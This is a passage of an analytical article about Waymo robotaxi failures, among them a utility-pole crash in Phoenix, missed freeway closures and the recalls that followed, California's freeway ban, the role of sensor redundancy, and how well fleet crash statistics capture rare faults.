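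The January case is less clear. The weather and light were good, and a school bus on a city street is not unusual, but the car was on the far side of a five-lane road. The question to the assistant suggests that the software was uncertain about the lights or the arms. Distance, viewing angle or the background could have caused this uncertainty. Waymo could investigate by rerunning the recording with the same bus on a narrower street, and then with the same bus at the same size in front of different buildings.

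The rule about making way is somewhat like a learned shortcut, because moving out of a bus's way is right in most encounters but wrong when the bus has stopped so that children can cross. Uber's software in Tempe similarly relied on an expectation that was usually correct. Waymo does not say how much of its car's decision came from written rules and how much from a trained model.

### A pole without a kerb

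On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley. The poles there stood at street level, inside yellow lines, according to The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score*. The Robot Report adds that the car was pulling over at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

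- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The report does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates the harm a collision with the object would do. The perception system could score the pole only if it had detected it, so the error was in the score rather than in detection.

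The map wrongly left out the hard edge of the roadway. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb, so a car that stays on its own side of the kerb will not hit them, even if the software badly underestimates how solid they are. In the alley, the poles stood on the same surface as the car. With no hard edge in the map, only the damage score could keep the car away from the pole.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on the safety engineer Philip Koopman's blog, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley safely. The danger came from pulling over in an area that the map showed as safe but that contained a pole. The post also asks how poles with a low damage score got through peer review, simulation and road tests. Kerbs may have hidden the mistake. On an ordinary street they keep cars away from poles, so the score could be wrong for every pole without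 anybody noticing.

Poor visibility is an unlikely cause. A car braking gently from 8 mph stops in about 2 metres, and at that range a pole is a large object for both camera and lidar.

The surroundings clearly mattered in this crash, and the public record comes closer here than in the other incidents to showing that ordinary surroundings would have prevented it. By Waymo's account, the crash had four necessary conditions, and a hard edge in the map would have removed one of them. But that edge is a feature of the map, not the camera image, so its absence is not evidence of whether a vision model had learned to rely on kerbs.

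The cause of the low score is unknown. Objects that stand on a driving surface are often light and movable, such as cones, bags and bins. A model trained on enough of them could learn to give a low score to anything in that position, which would be a case of background dependence. The model could equally have mistaken the pole's wood for something softer, wherever the pole stood. A test could distinguish the two explanations by moving the same pole behind a kerb in the sensor data and checking whether its score changed. Waymo has not published such a test.

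Waymo corrected both the software and the map within about two weeks. The new software responds better to poles and similar permanent objects, and the new map includes hard edges beside them.

### Ramp signs and cones

The freeway closures of 2026 provide better evidence of a recognition failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo wrote that six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April.

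On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The report does not give the number of cars affected by each problem. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. That would fit a conflict between hazards, but a passenger can't tell what the software had recognised.

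Recognising a cone is easier than recognising a closed lane. American guidelines allow gaps of about 20 metres between the cones that taper off a lane at 65 mph, and gaps of about 40 metres between cones further along. A car is less than 5 metres long, so software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will classify every gap as usable space. To detect the closure, the software has to connect the cones into a line and classify the empty road behind them as closed. A system can therefore fail at this task by using too little context, as well as by using the wrong kind.

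The thirteen incidents happened on only three days, whereas rare, independent misses would have been spread over many days and places. The cars run the same software, so if one misses a closure, the next to arrive will probably miss it too. The thirteen incidents may therefore have involved as few as three difficult sites.

The clustering suggests that something about each site was responsible, possibly the background, the design or position of the signs, the layout of the lanes, or the lack of any warning in the map. The report gives no information about light or visibility. A closure sign beside a ramp is in its normal place, so its immediate surroundings were probably ordinary, but the closure itself was unusual. Nearly all mapped lanes are open nearly all the time, so software that treats mapped lanes as open by default will seldom be wrong.

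Waymo began installing a corrective update on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance. Changing recognition and priorities together reduced the risk whichever was at fault, but made it harder for outsiders to tell which had mattered more.

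### A second freeway ban

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

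California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states. To resume in California, it must provide evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

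The manoeuvre on Interstate 280 was a traffic break, in which patrol cars move slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. An officer eventually swerved in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo has not published what the software detected. It may have failed to recognise the patrol cars or their lights, or it may have recognised every patrol car and still treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

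Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The one concerning the closed lanes had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, and the cars stayed off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes no cause beyond "unusual circumstances", so it is unclear whether the June update failed to improve recognition enough or the new closures involved a different fault.

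The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view. Recognition had worked until then, so the fault was more likely in how the software handled a signal it could no longer see. A remembered hand signal is less reliable than a remembered stop sign, because an officer can change the signal while out of view. Waymo had already corrected this fault on 6 November.

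An earlier recall involved a similar gap between detecting a hazard and responding to it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, and slow down but not stop.

### Where a second sensor helps

Waymo's lidar, radar and detailed maps can limit the harm when a camera model relies on a spurious correlation. If the model has learned to associate vehicles with certain settings, it may miss a vehicle elsewhere. But the vehicle still reflects the lidar's laser light, so the software can avoid the occupied space without identifying what is in it.

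Suppose a camera misses 1 percent of obstacles in ordinary places and 20 percent in unusual ones, while a lidar misses 1 percent in both. If the errors are independent and the car responds when either sensor detects something, it misses 0.01 percent of obstacles in ordinary places and 0.2 percent in unusual ones. The camera's shortcut still makes the car 20 times as likely to miss an obstacle in an unusual place, but the risk is now small.

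If a later stage also wrongly dismisses 0.5 percent of the obstacles that either sensor has detected, the car fails to respond to 0.7 percent of obstacles in unusual places. More than two thirds of those failures come from the later stage, so a third sensor would make little difference. The pole in Phoenix is an example of a failure at the later stage, since the perception system detected the pole and then underrated it.

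Lidar and radar also can't replace a camera when the information is in colour, light or writing.

| Object | What lidar can measure | What a map can contain | What depends on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | Position and shape | The pole or a road edge | Little |
| Stopped school bus | Size, shape, possibly the stop arm | Not where the bus will stop today | Whether the red lights are flashing |
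| Line of cones | Position of each cone | The closure, if somebody reported it | Colour and markings |
| Ramp closure sign | A flat panel | The closure, if somebody reported it | The words |
| Officer directing traffic | Position, and at close range the arms | Nothing | Much of the gesture |

A camera model that depends on the background would do the most harm in the lower rows and with the bus's lights, where the other sensors provide only part of the information needed. Maps help little there, because the closures, buses and officers were all temporary. Maps can also fail with permanent objects, and the map of the alley in Phoenix was wrong at the place where the software needed it.

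Remote assistants are another backup. They could catch a camera's error because a person judges a scene differently from a model, but only if the software flags its uncertainty and requests help. If a detector misses a closure sign entirely, the miss won't trigger a request. Remote assistants can also make mistakes, as one did in Austin.

### How often these failures injure people

Waymo's fleet figures are the best available evidence on injuries. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Potter also cites the company's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

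Waymo divides the number of crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault, by the miles they drove, and compares this rate with an estimate for people driving in comparable conditions. The human rate is harder to determine because police records leave out some minor crashes and because the roads, times of day and vehicles have to match. Choices about how to handle these problems could shift the result by some percentage points, but to erase an 82 percent difference, the estimated human rate would have to be more than five times the true rate.

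Waymo carried out the analysis itself, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat it. The figure is also an average over all driving, which is a more important limitation for these cases. California's regulator restricted the cars despite this average, because a low overall crash rate doesn't show that they are safe around road workers. The average is also weighted towards city streets, because Waymo's cars had covered 100 million miles by July 2025, before the company offered freeway rides to the public in Los Angeles.

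A rare fault can be serious without affecting the fleet figures. The citations from autumn 2025 imply that a car passes a school bus illegally once every 1.2 million miles. If one such pass in a thousand injured a child, the expected number of injured children over 270 million miles would be about 0.2, with an 80 percent chance of no injury at all. The fleet figures could therefore look the same whether or not Waymo had fixed the fault.

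None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn led to a collision. Even if the incidents were independent, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a collision in almost one incident out of four. The uncertainty is greater still because the incidents were clustered.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had about three over the distance Waymo analysed. Even a total of zero could still be due to chance.

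The bus cases involved no injuries, but a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Nothing published so far connects that collision with the fault in the bus recall or with the child's surroundings.
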